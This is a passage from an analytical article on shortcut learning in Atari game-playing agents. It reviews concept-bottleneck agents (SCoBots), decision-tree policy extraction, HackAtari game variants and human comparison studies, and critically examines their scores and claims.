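The idea comes from image classification. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two functions, so that its prediction for an input x is

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g turns the image into a short list of concepts, and f makes the prediction from that list alone. In one of their tasks, x is an X-ray of a knee, the concepts are ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and ŷ is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees with the value of a concept can change it and see how the prediction changes. When the team corrected two of the ten concepts, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

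A bottleneck can also make a model rely less on a shortcut. Koh and colleagues trained models on images that showed each bird species against its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%. Their concepts described features of the bird, such as wing colour, and not the background. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts does not necessarily make a model more robust, which turned out to matter in Pong.

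Concepts learned by a network may encode more than their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still describes such models as prone to leaking unwanted information. The main SCoBot experiments largely avoid this problem because they take the objects from the console's memory and compute everything else, such as the distance to the ball, with fixed formulas.

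### From the screen to a move

A SCoBot chooses its action in three stages:

s_t —ω→ Ω_t —μ→ Γ_t —ρ→ a_t

Here s_t stands for the most recent frames at time t. The object extractor ω turns them into Ω_t, a list of objects with properties such as position, previous position, size and colour. Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari for this stage. The relation extractor μ then applies a fixed set of functions to the objects to produce Γ_t, which contains values such as distances along each axis, speeds and velocities. Γ_t can also include plain properties such as an object's height. The action selector ρ uses Γ_t to choose the action a_t.

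Concept bottlenecks in image classifiers mostly use attributes of single objects. Those for game-playing agents add relations between objects, because a good move usually depends on where two objects are relative to each other.

The action selector begins as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, which PPO trains in the usual way. Its inputs have names, but a person still can't easily follow how it combines them. The team therefore converts it into a decision tree with VIPER, an algorithm from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER works in rounds:

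1. The trained network plays, and the algorithm records each state with the action the network chose.
2. A standard method fits a decision tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes take it into states that the network rarely reaches, and the algorithm records what the network would have done there.
4. The algorithm fits a new tree to all the examples so far and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best tree.

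VIPER also concentrates on the states where a mistake would be costly. It samples each state in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward the network can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect after taking action a there. The difference is the cost of the worst possible move. PPO doesn't estimate Q, so VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each action. If the network chooses "up" with probability 0.98 and gives the other two moves 0.01 each, the weight is ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. If it is nearly indifferent, with 0.34 for one move and 0.33 for each of the others, the weight is only 0.03.

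In Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored a perfect 21. A version without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Bastani and colleagues gave the tree information about only the ball and the agent's own paddle, so it won every point without access to the opponent's paddle, six years before anyone reported the shortcut.

A tree made this way imitates the network's moves, good or bad. If the network follows the opponent's paddle and the tree can test that paddle's position, the tree will probably follow it too.

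### One Pong frame

Suppose the ball is at (100, 60), measured in pixels from the top left of the screen, and was at (96, 63) one step earlier. The agent's paddle is at (140, 140) and the opponent's at (16, 64). These positions are the part of Ω_t that matters here.

The relation extractor subtracts heights. The agent's paddle is 140 − 60 = 80 pixels below the ball and 140 − 64 = 76 pixels below the opponent's paddle. The ball's velocity is (4, −3), so its speed is 5 pixels per step. Γ_t contains these numbers and many others.

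An overview figure in the conference paper by Delfosse and colleagues shows four sample tests from the tree. Three check whether the vertical distance between ball and agent exceeds −3, 63 and 72, and the fourth checks whether the distance between opponent and agent exceeds 24. The example frame passes all four, and the sensible move is up.

If the opponent has stopped at height 150, as it might in LazyEnemy, the distance between the paddles becomes 140 − 150 = −10, and the frame fails the test against 24. The tree then takes a different branch, although the ball and the agent's paddle are in the same positions as before.

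### Removing concepts

A person can prune a SCoBot by deleting concepts before training. Delfosse and colleagues allow the deletion of objects or their properties, whole relations such as colour, a relation between one particular pair of objects, and redundant actions.

For Pong, the researchers pruned the opponent's paddle from the agent's concepts, which produced the agent that could play both the original game and NoEnemy. It averaged 17.5 in the original, no worse than the unpruned agent's 17.2.

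Delfosse and colleagues also suggest deleting only the distance between the two paddles, but that may not be enough if both heights remain in the input. PPO first trains a neural network, which can learn to subtract one height from the other. The team's own test without relations suggests this too, since neural agents that received no relations did clearly worse on only one of the nine games, Seaquest, whereas the decision trees did worse on six. A tree that tests one number at a time can't subtract, so it has to approximate "the paddle is below the ball" with many separate tests on the two heights.

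Pruning can also remove useful information. In Boxing, the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 when a person chose the concepts. The shortened list left out previous positions, speeds and velocities, so the agent could no longer tell which way its rival was moving, which may well explain the drop.

### Adding rewards

The other way to intervene is to add a reward computed from the concepts:

R_exp(Γ_t) = Σ α_g · g, summed over all concepts g in Γ_t

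A person sets each coefficient α_g. A positive coefficient rewards the agent for a large value of the concept, and a negative one penalizes the agent for it. The bonus that taught Pong agents to stay level with the ball used a negative coefficient on the vertical distance between paddle and ball.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. Punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch. This fault differs from the one in Pong because the agent is doing exactly what the game rewards.

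The team describes its extra reward as based on the distance to the joey. Specifically, the code in the appendix rewards the agent for moving left and right on alternate floors, and adds a fifth of a point for each pixel climbed. With this reward, the agents completed the level in every test, which neither pixel-based agents nor unguided SCoBots did. But the team had in effect written the route into the reward. HackAtari can't move the ladders, so the team could not easily check whether the agent would find the joey by another route.

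Skiing is hard for a different reason, the long delay before missed gates affect the score. The team first rewarded the agent for its horizontal position relative to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. The final reward paid for progress towards the flags and for downhill speed:

R_exp = Σ [D(player, flag)_{t−1} − D(player, flag)_t] + v_y

The sum runs over the two flags, D is the distance, and v_y is the vertical speed. The order of the two distances here follows the team's description; the paper prints them in the opposite order, which would reward an agent for moving away if D is an ordinary distance. Guided agents averaged −6,530, against −23,004 without guidance. Delfosse and colleagues call the guided average a human score, but it normalizes to 0.83, slightly below the reference player.

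### Scores on nine games

All the agents had the same amount of training as those in the Pong tests. "Guided" agents had pruned concepts and, in some games, extra rewards.

| Game | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Pixel-based PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
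| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots at least match pixel-based agents on all nine games and slightly outperform them on five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. The results in the unguided column fit this conclusion, apart from a trivial deficit in Freeway, but the Boxing result in the guided column does not.

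The guided agent's Tennis score is exactly 0.0 with no variation, which is what an agent would get by never really playing. Bellemare and colleagues had noticed this trick in the same game years earlier. If the guided agent did the same, it found a loophole even with a person choosing its concepts.

The comparison also favours SCoBots somewhat. They received almost perfect lists of objects, while the pixel-based agents had to learn to interpret raw images in a tenth of the usual training. With the older settings, which lack sticky actions, the team's pixel-based PPO agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, but the paper gives no SCoBot scores under those settings. It is safer to conclude that forcing a policy to use named concepts did not reduce performance much on these games.

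To test how much the agents depended on accurate lists, the team gave each object a 5% chance of being hidden and added random errors to positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents trained under these conditions did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. These were the neural versions, so the result doesn't show how well the decision trees would perform under the same conditions.

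### What the bottleneck did and what people did

Without guidance, SCoBots learned the same Pong shortcut as the pixel-based agents. Koh and colleagues had warned about this case. The bird classifier improved because its concepts left out the background, but in Pong the misleading cue was itself one of the concepts, correctly measured and clearly named.

In their conference slides, Delfosse and colleagues conclude that agents "must rely on human understandable concepts". The unguided Pong agent did rely on an easily understood concept, the height of a paddle. Their results support the weaker claim that such concepts make a bad rule easier to find and remove.

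The bottleneck made the agent's path through the tree readable and the opponent easy to remove from its inputs. People still had to notice that the path was strange, confirm the problem with altered games and decide which inputs to remove. Someone could apply the same repair to a pixel-based agent by painting over the opponent during training, though that would be slower. In either case, a person has to suspect the right object first, which is harder in a game with dozens of objects than in one with three.

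In later tests on simplified games, Delfosse and colleagues similarly found that object-centric agents, including SCoBots, coped better with changed appearances but still relied on some shortcuts when the games' behaviour changed.

### Policies as editable programs

A pruned SCoBot has to train again from the start. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, a method meant to let people correct a finished policy. It also fits a tree to a trained network, then prints the tree as a short Python program of if-else statements.

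The method's trees can test single quantities and the difference between any two, such as the agent's height minus the ball's, so a person doesn't need to supply a list of relations. The method also drops quantities that never change, which reduced the inputs for Seaquest from 172 to 54. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. Trees restricted to single quantities did not come close to this performance at any size.

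The printed Pong program scores 15.5. One of its six tests checks the opponent's vertical position, and it applies only when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half. If the opponent is high on the screen, the agent's paddle moves down, and otherwise it moves up. So the agent doesn't simply copy the opponent, but its play still depends on the opponent's position.

Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that one line. Without retraining, the edited program played the original game as well as before and no longer lost performance on LazyEnemy. In Seaquest, they added a line at the top that sends the submarine up whenever a certain diver's position is above zero. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

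Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy, and INTERPRETER's was rated the easiest to explain, interpret and trust. The ratings are weak evidence that people would catch a shortcut, because the instructions told participants they didn't have to read the policies carefully, and nobody had to find a fault. The SCoBot policy in the survey was a long set of rules from an earlier version of the method, so the ratings don't apply to the later decision trees.

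In Tennis, even a 64-node program performed worse than the network. The team improved the result by extracting one program for each side of the net and switching between them.

### Learning the objects from pixels

SCoBots and INTERPRETER took their objects from the console's memory, but a robot with a camera, for example, has no such memory to read. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built the first SCoBot that learns to find objects in the game's images.

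Their extractor learns to redraw each frame from separate descriptions of the background and the objects, and it uses motion between frames to locate the objects better. A clustering step then sorts the objects into classes, and a simple tracker links them from one frame to the next. Labels from OCAtari serve only to name the classes. In the last stage, another algorithm, ECLAIRE, extracts if-then rules from the trained network.

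The scores show where performance is lost. "Exact" objects come from OCAtari, and "learned" objects come from the new extractor. The Pong agents used a pruned set of concepts, while the Boxing agents used the full set.

| Action selector and objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, exact | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network, learned | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, exact | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, learned | 14.4 | 51.8 |

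In Pong, the complete system loses fewer than five points. In Boxing, the learned extractor alone lowers the network's score by 28 points, and converting the network to rules lowers it by another 13. Grandien and colleagues describe this as errors accumulating from stage to stage. They trained each agent from a single seed, so small differences mean little, but pruning clearly mattered in Pong, where the rules averaged −7.6 with learned objects and the full set of concepts.

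The extractor did worst in Skiing, where it identified about four out of five objects correctly and mistook many trees for the player. The team thought this was probably not good enough for an agent, but they left Skiing out of the agent tests because its reward comes after a long delay. The rules were also hard to read because there were many of them, with long lists of conditions, and several rules with different actions could apply to the same frame. A person may therefore still be unable to see why such an agent moved, even though it has named concepts at every stage.

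### Costs

The good scores on nine games therefore depend heavily on a near-perfect object extractor. The errors in the 5% and 3-pixel test were milder than those in Skiing, where the extractor failed to distinguish the most important object from the scenery.

People also have to choose the relations, and the number of relations between pairs of objects grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. Delfosse and colleagues report an average training time of about 7.6 hours for guided SCoBots, 10.8 for pixel-based agents and 12.5 for unguided SCoBots. In Seaquest, which has many objects, an unguided SCoBot took more than 25 hours. Unguided SCoBots still trained faster than pixel-based agents on six of the nine games, so keeping every relation makes training slow mainly in games with many objects.

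Some games, such as the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, don't reduce well to a list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues leave mazes and platform games to future work, and none of their nine games is a maze. A missing item can be just as damaging in a simpler game. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the list for Seaquest omits the oxygen bar, the agent can't learn to act on its oxygen level.

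## The first tests across several games (June 2024)

The concept-bottleneck experiments had exposed one shortcut, in Pong. When Delfosse and colleagues released HackAtari in June 2024, they used it to test ordinary pixel-based agents on nine variants of eight games. They also asked a few people to play the variants and trained new agents directly on each one. The new agents matter most for interpreting the results, because they help show whether an agent failed because its policy didn't carry over or because PPO can't find any points in that variant.

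### Nine variants

The team trained PPO agents on the original games with three random seeds, for 10 million frames each. (The appendix lists the same figure as timesteps, which would mean 40 million frames if each step covered four.) The agents then played the original and the variant without further learning, and the team averaged their scores over 30 episodes. An episode ended early if it reached 100,000 frames or 50,000 points.

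The human players practised an original game until they felt comfortable with it. They then played it for five minutes and switched to the variant, which they had never seen. Each human average covers at least three people, far fewer than in the 2025 study by Delfosse and colleagues.

Pong's variant is LazyEnemy. The Boxing variant disables one of the player's arms, though the paper is inconsistent about which one. Donkey Kong has no barrels, Kangaroo has no monkeys or coconuts, and Space Invaders has none of the shields that normally block shots from both sides. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes, the floes stay still. Ms. Pac-Man has a different maze. Freeway has two variants, one with cars that drive in line and one with all-black cars.

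| Game and variant | PPO, original | Same PPO, variant | PPO trained on variant | Humans, original | Humans, variant | Random, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Freeway, aligned cars | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
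| Frostbite, static ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 | 59 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 | 135 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 | 109 |

The agents trained on the original games did worse on all nine variants, while the human averages rose on every variant except Boxing. Delfosse and colleagues sum this up on their conference poster as "RL agents cannot adapt to simplifications". That fits some rows, but others have different explanations.

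### Pong

PPO's average fell from 16.0 in the original game to −12.6 on LazyEnemy. An agent that loses every game by that average margin still scores about eight points per game, while random play scores about one. In the earlier tests with the opponent hidden, PPO had dropped to the level of random play.

Those eight points don't necessarily mean that the agents were following the ball. If the opponent returns the ball almost flat, the ball arrives near the height where the opponent hit it, so an agent that copies the motionless paddle will be in the right place. The variant also makes the opponent easier to beat. Or the agents may have used the ball to some extent. An average score can't distinguish between these explanations.

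The human players did no better than the agents whose scores had just collapsed. They averaged −13.7 in the original and −12.2 on LazyEnemy, so PPO's −12.6 is about the human level measured in this experiment. These players were clearly weaker than the reference player in the usual human-normalized scores, who got 14.6.

The changes in score are more useful to compare. PPO lost 28.6 points, while the people gained 1.5. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people were already losing by 14 points and couldn't fall much further before reaching the minimum of −21. Their scores on LazyEnemy also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.4, so the small gain means little.

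The agents trained on LazyEnemy provide better evidence that the variant isn't too hard. They averaged 18.1, slightly more than PPO scored in the original game. While the ball flies towards them, the opponent's paddle shows only where the ball started, so they must have learned to position their own paddle mainly from the ball. The ball's flickering evidently doesn't prevent PPO from learning this. C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of a single average, also learned the variant, so both algorithms can learn the intended skill from pixels.

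### How much of a policy carries over

A raw drop in score combines two effects: the variant may offer more or fewer points than the original, and the old policy may suit it badly. The directly trained agents allow a rough separation. For each variant, one can calculate

share carried over = (old agent − random) / (new agent − random)

where the old agent trained on the original, the new one trained on the variant, and all three scores come from the variant. In Pong, this is (−12.6 + 20.1) / (18.1 + 20.1), or about 20%.

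The share is 75% for Freeway with black cars and 70% with aligned cars. It is lower in Space Invaders (36%), Frostbite (22%), Ms. Pac-Man (15%) and Boxing (14%). It cannot be calculated for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong because all three scores are zero.

In Frostbite, the old agents' score fell only from 313 to 265 with static ice, but new agents scored 991 on the same variant. PPO could therefore earn about three times the old agents' original score with static ice, and the old agents failed to take advantage of it. Similarly, new agents in Space Invaders scored 1,181 without the shields, compared with 724 for PPO in the original game.

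The share compares the old agents with what PPO learns in a short training run, which can be far below good play. In Frostbite with static ice, people averaged 29,360, about 30 times the score of the new agents trained on that version.

Boxing has the lowest measurable share, but it is poor evidence of a shortcut. Human scores also fell, from 0.6 to −12.8, so the variant isn't a simplification. An agent that has learned to land punches with both arms would be expected to do badly after losing one. The new agents scored 82.2, so a different policy could still win comfortably, and the old policy failed to transfer. That failure doesn't show that the old policy relied on a misleading cue, because using both arms was a sound way to box.

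### Zeros in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong

The most striking results in the table are PPO's falls to zero in Kangaroo without dangers and Donkey Kong without barrels. In the edited Kangaroo, people could walk safely to the joey, and their average rose from 2,344 to 12,200. In the edited Donkey Kong, every human player reached the 50,000-point limit, so their average could have been higher without it.

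PPO also scored nothing after training on these variants, even though it had the same amount of training as before and people found the game much easier. Removing the dangers had also removed the rewards that PPO would normally find first. The Kangaroo variant has no monkeys to punch, and the remaining rewards are further up the level, where an agent that starts with random moves rarely goes.

The old agents' zeros therefore have at least two possible causes. In Kangaroo, the agents had learned to punch instead of climb, but they had also never had a realistic chance to learn that climbing is rewarded. The new agents' zeros show that the second cause is enough by itself to produce the same score.

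The team's test of an easier Kangaroo variant supports this explanation. The variant removes the dangers and starts the player on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey. Agents trained on it learned to reach the joey, so PPO can learn the behaviour once the reward is within reach. The original game gives agents little incentive to do so, since fighting the monkeys earned about 4.5 times as many points.

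A similar trick worked in Freeway, where the agent must cross all ten lanes to score a point. Without frame skipping, C51 failed to learn the game in 10 million steps. The team then trained it for 7 million steps with the cars stopped, followed by 3 million with normal traffic. It first learned that reaching the top earns a point, and then learned to avoid the cars.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) had reported a related problem in Amidar, a maze game in which the player scores by walking along each line of a grid for the first time. Even an agent trained with some of the enemies removed earned only 14% of the reward that the usual agent earned in the normal game. In both experiments, removing enemies made the game safer but did not make it easier for the learning algorithm.

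### Freeway and the human scores

With aligned cars, PPO's Freeway score fell from 31.4 to 20.4, losing its large advantage over human players, who averaged 22.4. New agents trained with aligned cars averaged 29.1, so roughly 2 of the 11 lost points may be due to the variant offering slightly fewer points, and about 9 to the old agents' policy being poorly suited to it.

Those 9 points could have more than one cause. An agent may have memorized the timing of gaps in the original traffic, which would be a shortcut of sorts. It may also have learned to avoid cars generally but misjudge their new speeds. Some of the remaining score may require no skill with traffic, because a chicken that only walks up will sometimes get across. The team did not test such an agent, so it is hard to tell how much of the 20.4 comes from reacting to the cars.

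The black-car variant leaves the traffic unchanged, yet the old agents lost about 7 points, which suggests they depend on how the cars look. The human average rose from 21.7 to 29.3, although painting the cars black shouldn't make the road much easier to cross. All the players had played the original first, so they may have improved through practice, or the gain may be chance in a small group. Practice could also have raised the human scores on the other variants, so small gains such as those in Pong and Space Invaders are not good evidence that a variant is easier. Practice is a less plausible explanation for Kangaroo, where the human average rose fivefold.

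### A new maze in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, the old agents' score fell from 2,312 to 456 in the new maze. New agents scored 2,228 there, so PPO could find almost as many points in the new maze as in the original. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the old agents had memorized a pattern of movement instead of learning to navigate.

This is plausible because training always began in the same maze. An agent could do well by learning which way to turn at each junction, without learning a general rule for finding pellets and avoiding walls. But an agent that had learned such a rule might get the same score if it couldn't recognize the new walls in the image.

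The Amidar experiments by Witty and colleagues suggest how to tell them apart. Their agents always trained from the same starting position. The researchers rebuilt the game so that they could change one thing at a time, and they moved the player, added lines and shifted enemies. In one example, they marked a single line of the grid as already walked, which brought the player slightly closer to finishing the level. The agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its previous value.

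The tests also covered ordinary situations that the agent would not normally reach. In some, a person or a different trained agent played the first part of the game and then handed control to the agent. In others, the agent played for a while, made 10 or 20 random moves and then continued. These tests took the agent off its usual route but kept the maze and the picture familiar.

Similar tests in Ms. Pac-Man could start the player somewhere else in the original maze or remove a few pellets from the usual route. An agent that navigates should head for the nearest remaining pellets, while one that has memorized a route should make its old turns, revisit empty corridors or get lost. HackAtari can also lock the ghosts in the middle of the maze, so that researchers wouldn't mistake a detour to escape a ghost for a failure to navigate. As in the Amidar study, they would need to train a new agent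 under each condition to check that the altered game can still be learned.

The agents' paths would be more informative than their scores. In Amidar, after the researchers moved the player or marked lines as walked, the agents mostly stood still, and some games ended before the agent had completed a single line. The network's internal responses to these screens were also unusually far from its responses to training screens. This looks more like a failure to recognize the situation than blind repetition of an old route, though an agent that had memorized its moves screen by screen might also stand still.

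Starting training games with 50 random moves gave the Amidar agents more varied experience, and they earned almost twice as much reward after a human start and in the altered games. Training for longer raised their score in the ordinary game but made them slightly worse at coping with changes.

### Rewards written by a language model

Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents on the Seaquest reward ChatGPT 3.5 had written, to get a more peaceful agent that rescues divers. They had given ChatGPT a short description of the game and the definitions of its objects, but not the score.

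The function rewards the agent for divers and destroyed enemies, and subtracts 0.1 when the submarine hits an enemy and 0.05 when a missile hits the submarine. It also subtracts 0.05 at every step when the oxygen level is 20 or lower, and a further 0.1 once the level reaches 10. PPO agents trained on this reward improved over time, so they could learn from it.

It is less clear whether the agents became peaceful. The reward function still gives points for shooting, and destroying two enemies is worth as much as rescuing one diver. An agent could therefore raise its reward without rescuing more divers, and the paper doesn't report how many divers the agents rescued. The team also found that agents with unlimited oxygen learned to collect groups of divers under the game's ordinary reward, and also shot more enemies. A shortage of oxygen may be part of the reason agents hadn't been rescuing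 divers.

In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested model-written rewards more systematically on Pong, Freeway, Skiing and Seaquest. They first asked the model to write functions for relations between objects, such as whether two objects collide. The model then used these functions to write a reward and rescaled it to between −1 and 1. PPO agents trained on this reward for 10 million frames, without access to the game's score.

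In Seaquest and Freeway, these agents did about as well as agents trained on the real score. In Pong they improved but still did worse than those agents. When the researchers left out the steps for relations and rescaling, the agents failed to learn Seaquest and Freeway. They failed at Freeway because the reward function had a bug and didn't correctly identify which chicken the player controlled. A person could find that bug by reading the code, which would be much harder with a reward computed by a neural network.

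Kaufmann and colleagues measured success by the score in the original games, so their experiment would not have detected a Pong agent that still followed the opponent's paddle after training on a model-written reward.

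## The 2025 test on simplified games, with human players

When Delfosse and colleagues released HackAtari in June 2024, only a handful of people had played its variants, and the team wrote that a broader user study was under way. They published the study in May 2025, together with tests of ten kinds of agent. They report that trained agents consistently lose much of their score on simplified games, while people mostly keep or improve theirs. They conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, and in the paper's title they make the broader claim that such agents are "not even close to human intelligence".

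### The argument from simplification

Delfosse and colleagues object to the usual tests on harder games because people struggle with those games too, so a drop in an agent's score may show only that it adapts poorly. If people find the altered game no harder, the intended skill should still be enough to play it, so an agent that fails probably learned something other than that skill.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the choice of test matters. Suppose agents that rely on a shortcut fail an altered game 90% of the time, and that before the test, a given agent seems equally likely to have learned a shortcut or the intended skill.

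| Altered game | Chance that an agent with the intended skill fails | Probability of a shortcut after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | 80% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53% |
| Simplified | 10% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% |
| Simplified, but with confusing new screens | 60% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% |

Failure on the simplified game is strong evidence of a shortcut, while failure on a harder game is almost no evidence, because nearly any agent would fail there. The last row is the main difficulty for the argument. Human scores help show that the game hasn't become harder, but they don't show how likely a neural network with the right skill is to fail on it.

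The LazyEnemy variant of Pong is close to the case in the second row. An agent that had learned to follow the ball would probably not fail on it, and the 2024 tests showed that PPO can learn the variant.

### Where the argument is weaker

A variant can be easier for people but remove the rewards that an agent has learned to earn, as Kangaroo without monkeys does. An agent that fails in that variant did not learn to climb to the joey, but it did not necessarily rely on a misleading cue.

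A variant can also remove a cue that was sensible to use. On the project's web page, Delfosse and colleagues say that agents fail at simple tasks such as crossing a road where no cars are moving, which is Freeway with its cars standing still. An agent may have learned to wait until a nearby car has passed, so if the car never moves, the agent could wait for the rest of the game.

That rule could be called a shortcut, depending on the definition, because it relies on cars always moving on, as they do in the training game. But the agent would be watching the right objects for the right reason, unlike a Pong agent that watches the opponent to predict where the ball will go. A researcher could check this explanation by recording where the chicken stops and whether a car is near it.

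People also bring knowledge that the agents lack. Someone who has never played Freeway knows that a parked car is less dangerous than a moving one, but an agent trained only on Freeway could not have learned this, because its training screens never showed a parked car. The human score therefore shows that the variant is easy for players with ordinary knowledge of the world, but not that it is easy for anyone who can play the original.

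People can also learn during the test, while the agents play the variant without further learning (zero-shot evaluation). After losing three points to an opponent that stands still, a person can try something else. A policy that receives only the last four frames cannot remember those points and will make the same mistake in the thirtieth episode as in the first. Part of the gap between people and agents may come from this difference rather than from what each had learned in the original game.

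Agents had been tested on simplified games before the 2025 study, although Delfosse and colleagues write that nobody had done this. The Amidar tests by Witty and colleagues in 2018 included a slightly easier screen, and the HackAtari paper had compared agents with people on easier games. The 2025 study was new mainly in its scale and in making simplification the main principle of the test.

### Games, agents and training

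The study covers 17 games. Delfosse and colleagues give the number of variants as 30 in one place, but their appendix lists 32. Their workshop poster divides the variants into strict simplifications, which should make a game easier, and changes that should leave the difficulty unchanged, such as new colours. The argument requires only that a change not make the game harder, since a skilled player should also be able to cope with one that leaves the difficulty unchanged.

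Six of the ten kinds of agent learn from pixels. Four of these, DQN, PPO, IMPALA and C51, had appeared in earlier work on Atari. The other two are MDQN (Munchausen DQN), which adds a term to the reward that depends on how strongly the agent favoured its chosen action, and i-DQN (iterated DQN), which learns several successive estimates of future reward at once. C51, MDQN and i-DQN are all close relatives of DQN, so if all six agents fail in the same way, they provide less independent evidence than six unrelated algorithms would.

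The remaining four are object-centric:

- The binary-mask agent receives an image in which objects are plain silhouettes on an empty background.
- The planes agent receives a separate silhouette image for each type of object, so it can distinguish a paddle from a ball even when their shapes are similar.
- OC-NN is a neural network that receives a list of objects and their properties.
- SCoBots, the concept-bottleneck agents, choose their moves from named relations between objects.

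*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) introduced the two mask designs to stop agents from relying on irrelevant background details.

Agents generally trained on the original games for 200 million frames, the customary amount and 20 times as much as in the June 2024 tests. This makes it harder to blame the failures on short training. The binary-mask and planes agents trained for only 40 million frames, so differences between them and the other agents could come from the input, the training time, or both. Each agent then played 30 episodes of a game without further learning.

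### The human players

Delfosse and colleagues ran an online study to test whether people cope with the variants. It covered 15 of the 17 games: Amidar, Asterix, Bank Heist, Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, River Raid, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the team kept the data of 128, according to the appendix, but the main text also gives the number as 134.

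Delfosse and colleagues have posted only one version of the paper, dated 27 May 2025, so no later version shows which numbers are right. The discrepancies are small. A difference of six participants would hardly change the overall result, but it could matter in a single game, which would have had only eight or nine players if each of 128 people played one game.

The order of play matters more because everyone played the original game first, as in 2024, so practice may have raised their scores on the variant. Researchers usually address this by having half the participants start with the variant, so that practice helps equally on both versions. Without that step, people could score slightly higher on the variant even if it were slightly harder than the original. A large gain is much less likely to come from practice alone.

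Average human scores rose on most of the 15 games but fell on Ms. Pac-Man. Practice should have raised scores, so the Ms. Pac-Man variant was probably harder for these players, and it doesn't meet the definition of a simplification. An agent's drop there may simply reflect a harder game. In the 2024 test, which had only a few players, the average human score rose in a new maze. If both studies used the same variant, the small group's result was misleading.

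### Measuring the change in score

Points in one game can't be compared with points in another, so Delfosse and colleagues use a relative measure. It first subtracts the score of random play, which leaves the part of the score that the player earned through skill, and then measures how much of that part the player gains or loses:

performance change = [(variant score − random score) − (original score − random score)] / (original score − random score)

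A value of 0 means the player does equally well on both versions. A value of −1, or −100%, means the player has fallen to the level of random play, and +1 means the margin over random play has doubled.

In Pong, random play scored −20.7 on the original game in the 2025 paper and −20.1 on LazyEnemy in the June 2024 HackAtari paper.

| | PPO | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 16.0 | −13.7 |
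| Margin over random play, original | 16.0 + 20.7 = 36.7 | −13.7 + 20.7 = 7.0 |
| LazyEnemy score | −12.6 | −12.2 |
| Margin over random play, LazyEnemy | −12.6 + 20.1 = 7.5 | −12.2 + 20.1 = 7.9 |
| Performance change | (7.5 − 36.7) / 36.7 = −0.80 | (7.9 − 7.0) / 7.0 = +0.13 |

PPO lost about 80% of its margin over random play, while the human players gained about 13%. If −20.1 is used as the random-play score for both versions, PPO's loss barely changes, to 79%, but the human gain rises to 23%. The human figure changes more because these players were barely better than random play, so small differences in the baseline have a large effect.

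The performance change measures how far each player moved from its own starting point, but not how well it played in the end. In the table, PPO and the human players ended up almost level on LazyEnemy, at 7.5 and 7.9 points above random play. A poor player who stays poor gets a better result on this measure than an excellent player who becomes mediocre. The measure therefore suits a search for shortcuts, since an agent with a shortcut starts high and falls, but it is a weaker basis for comparing intelligence in general.

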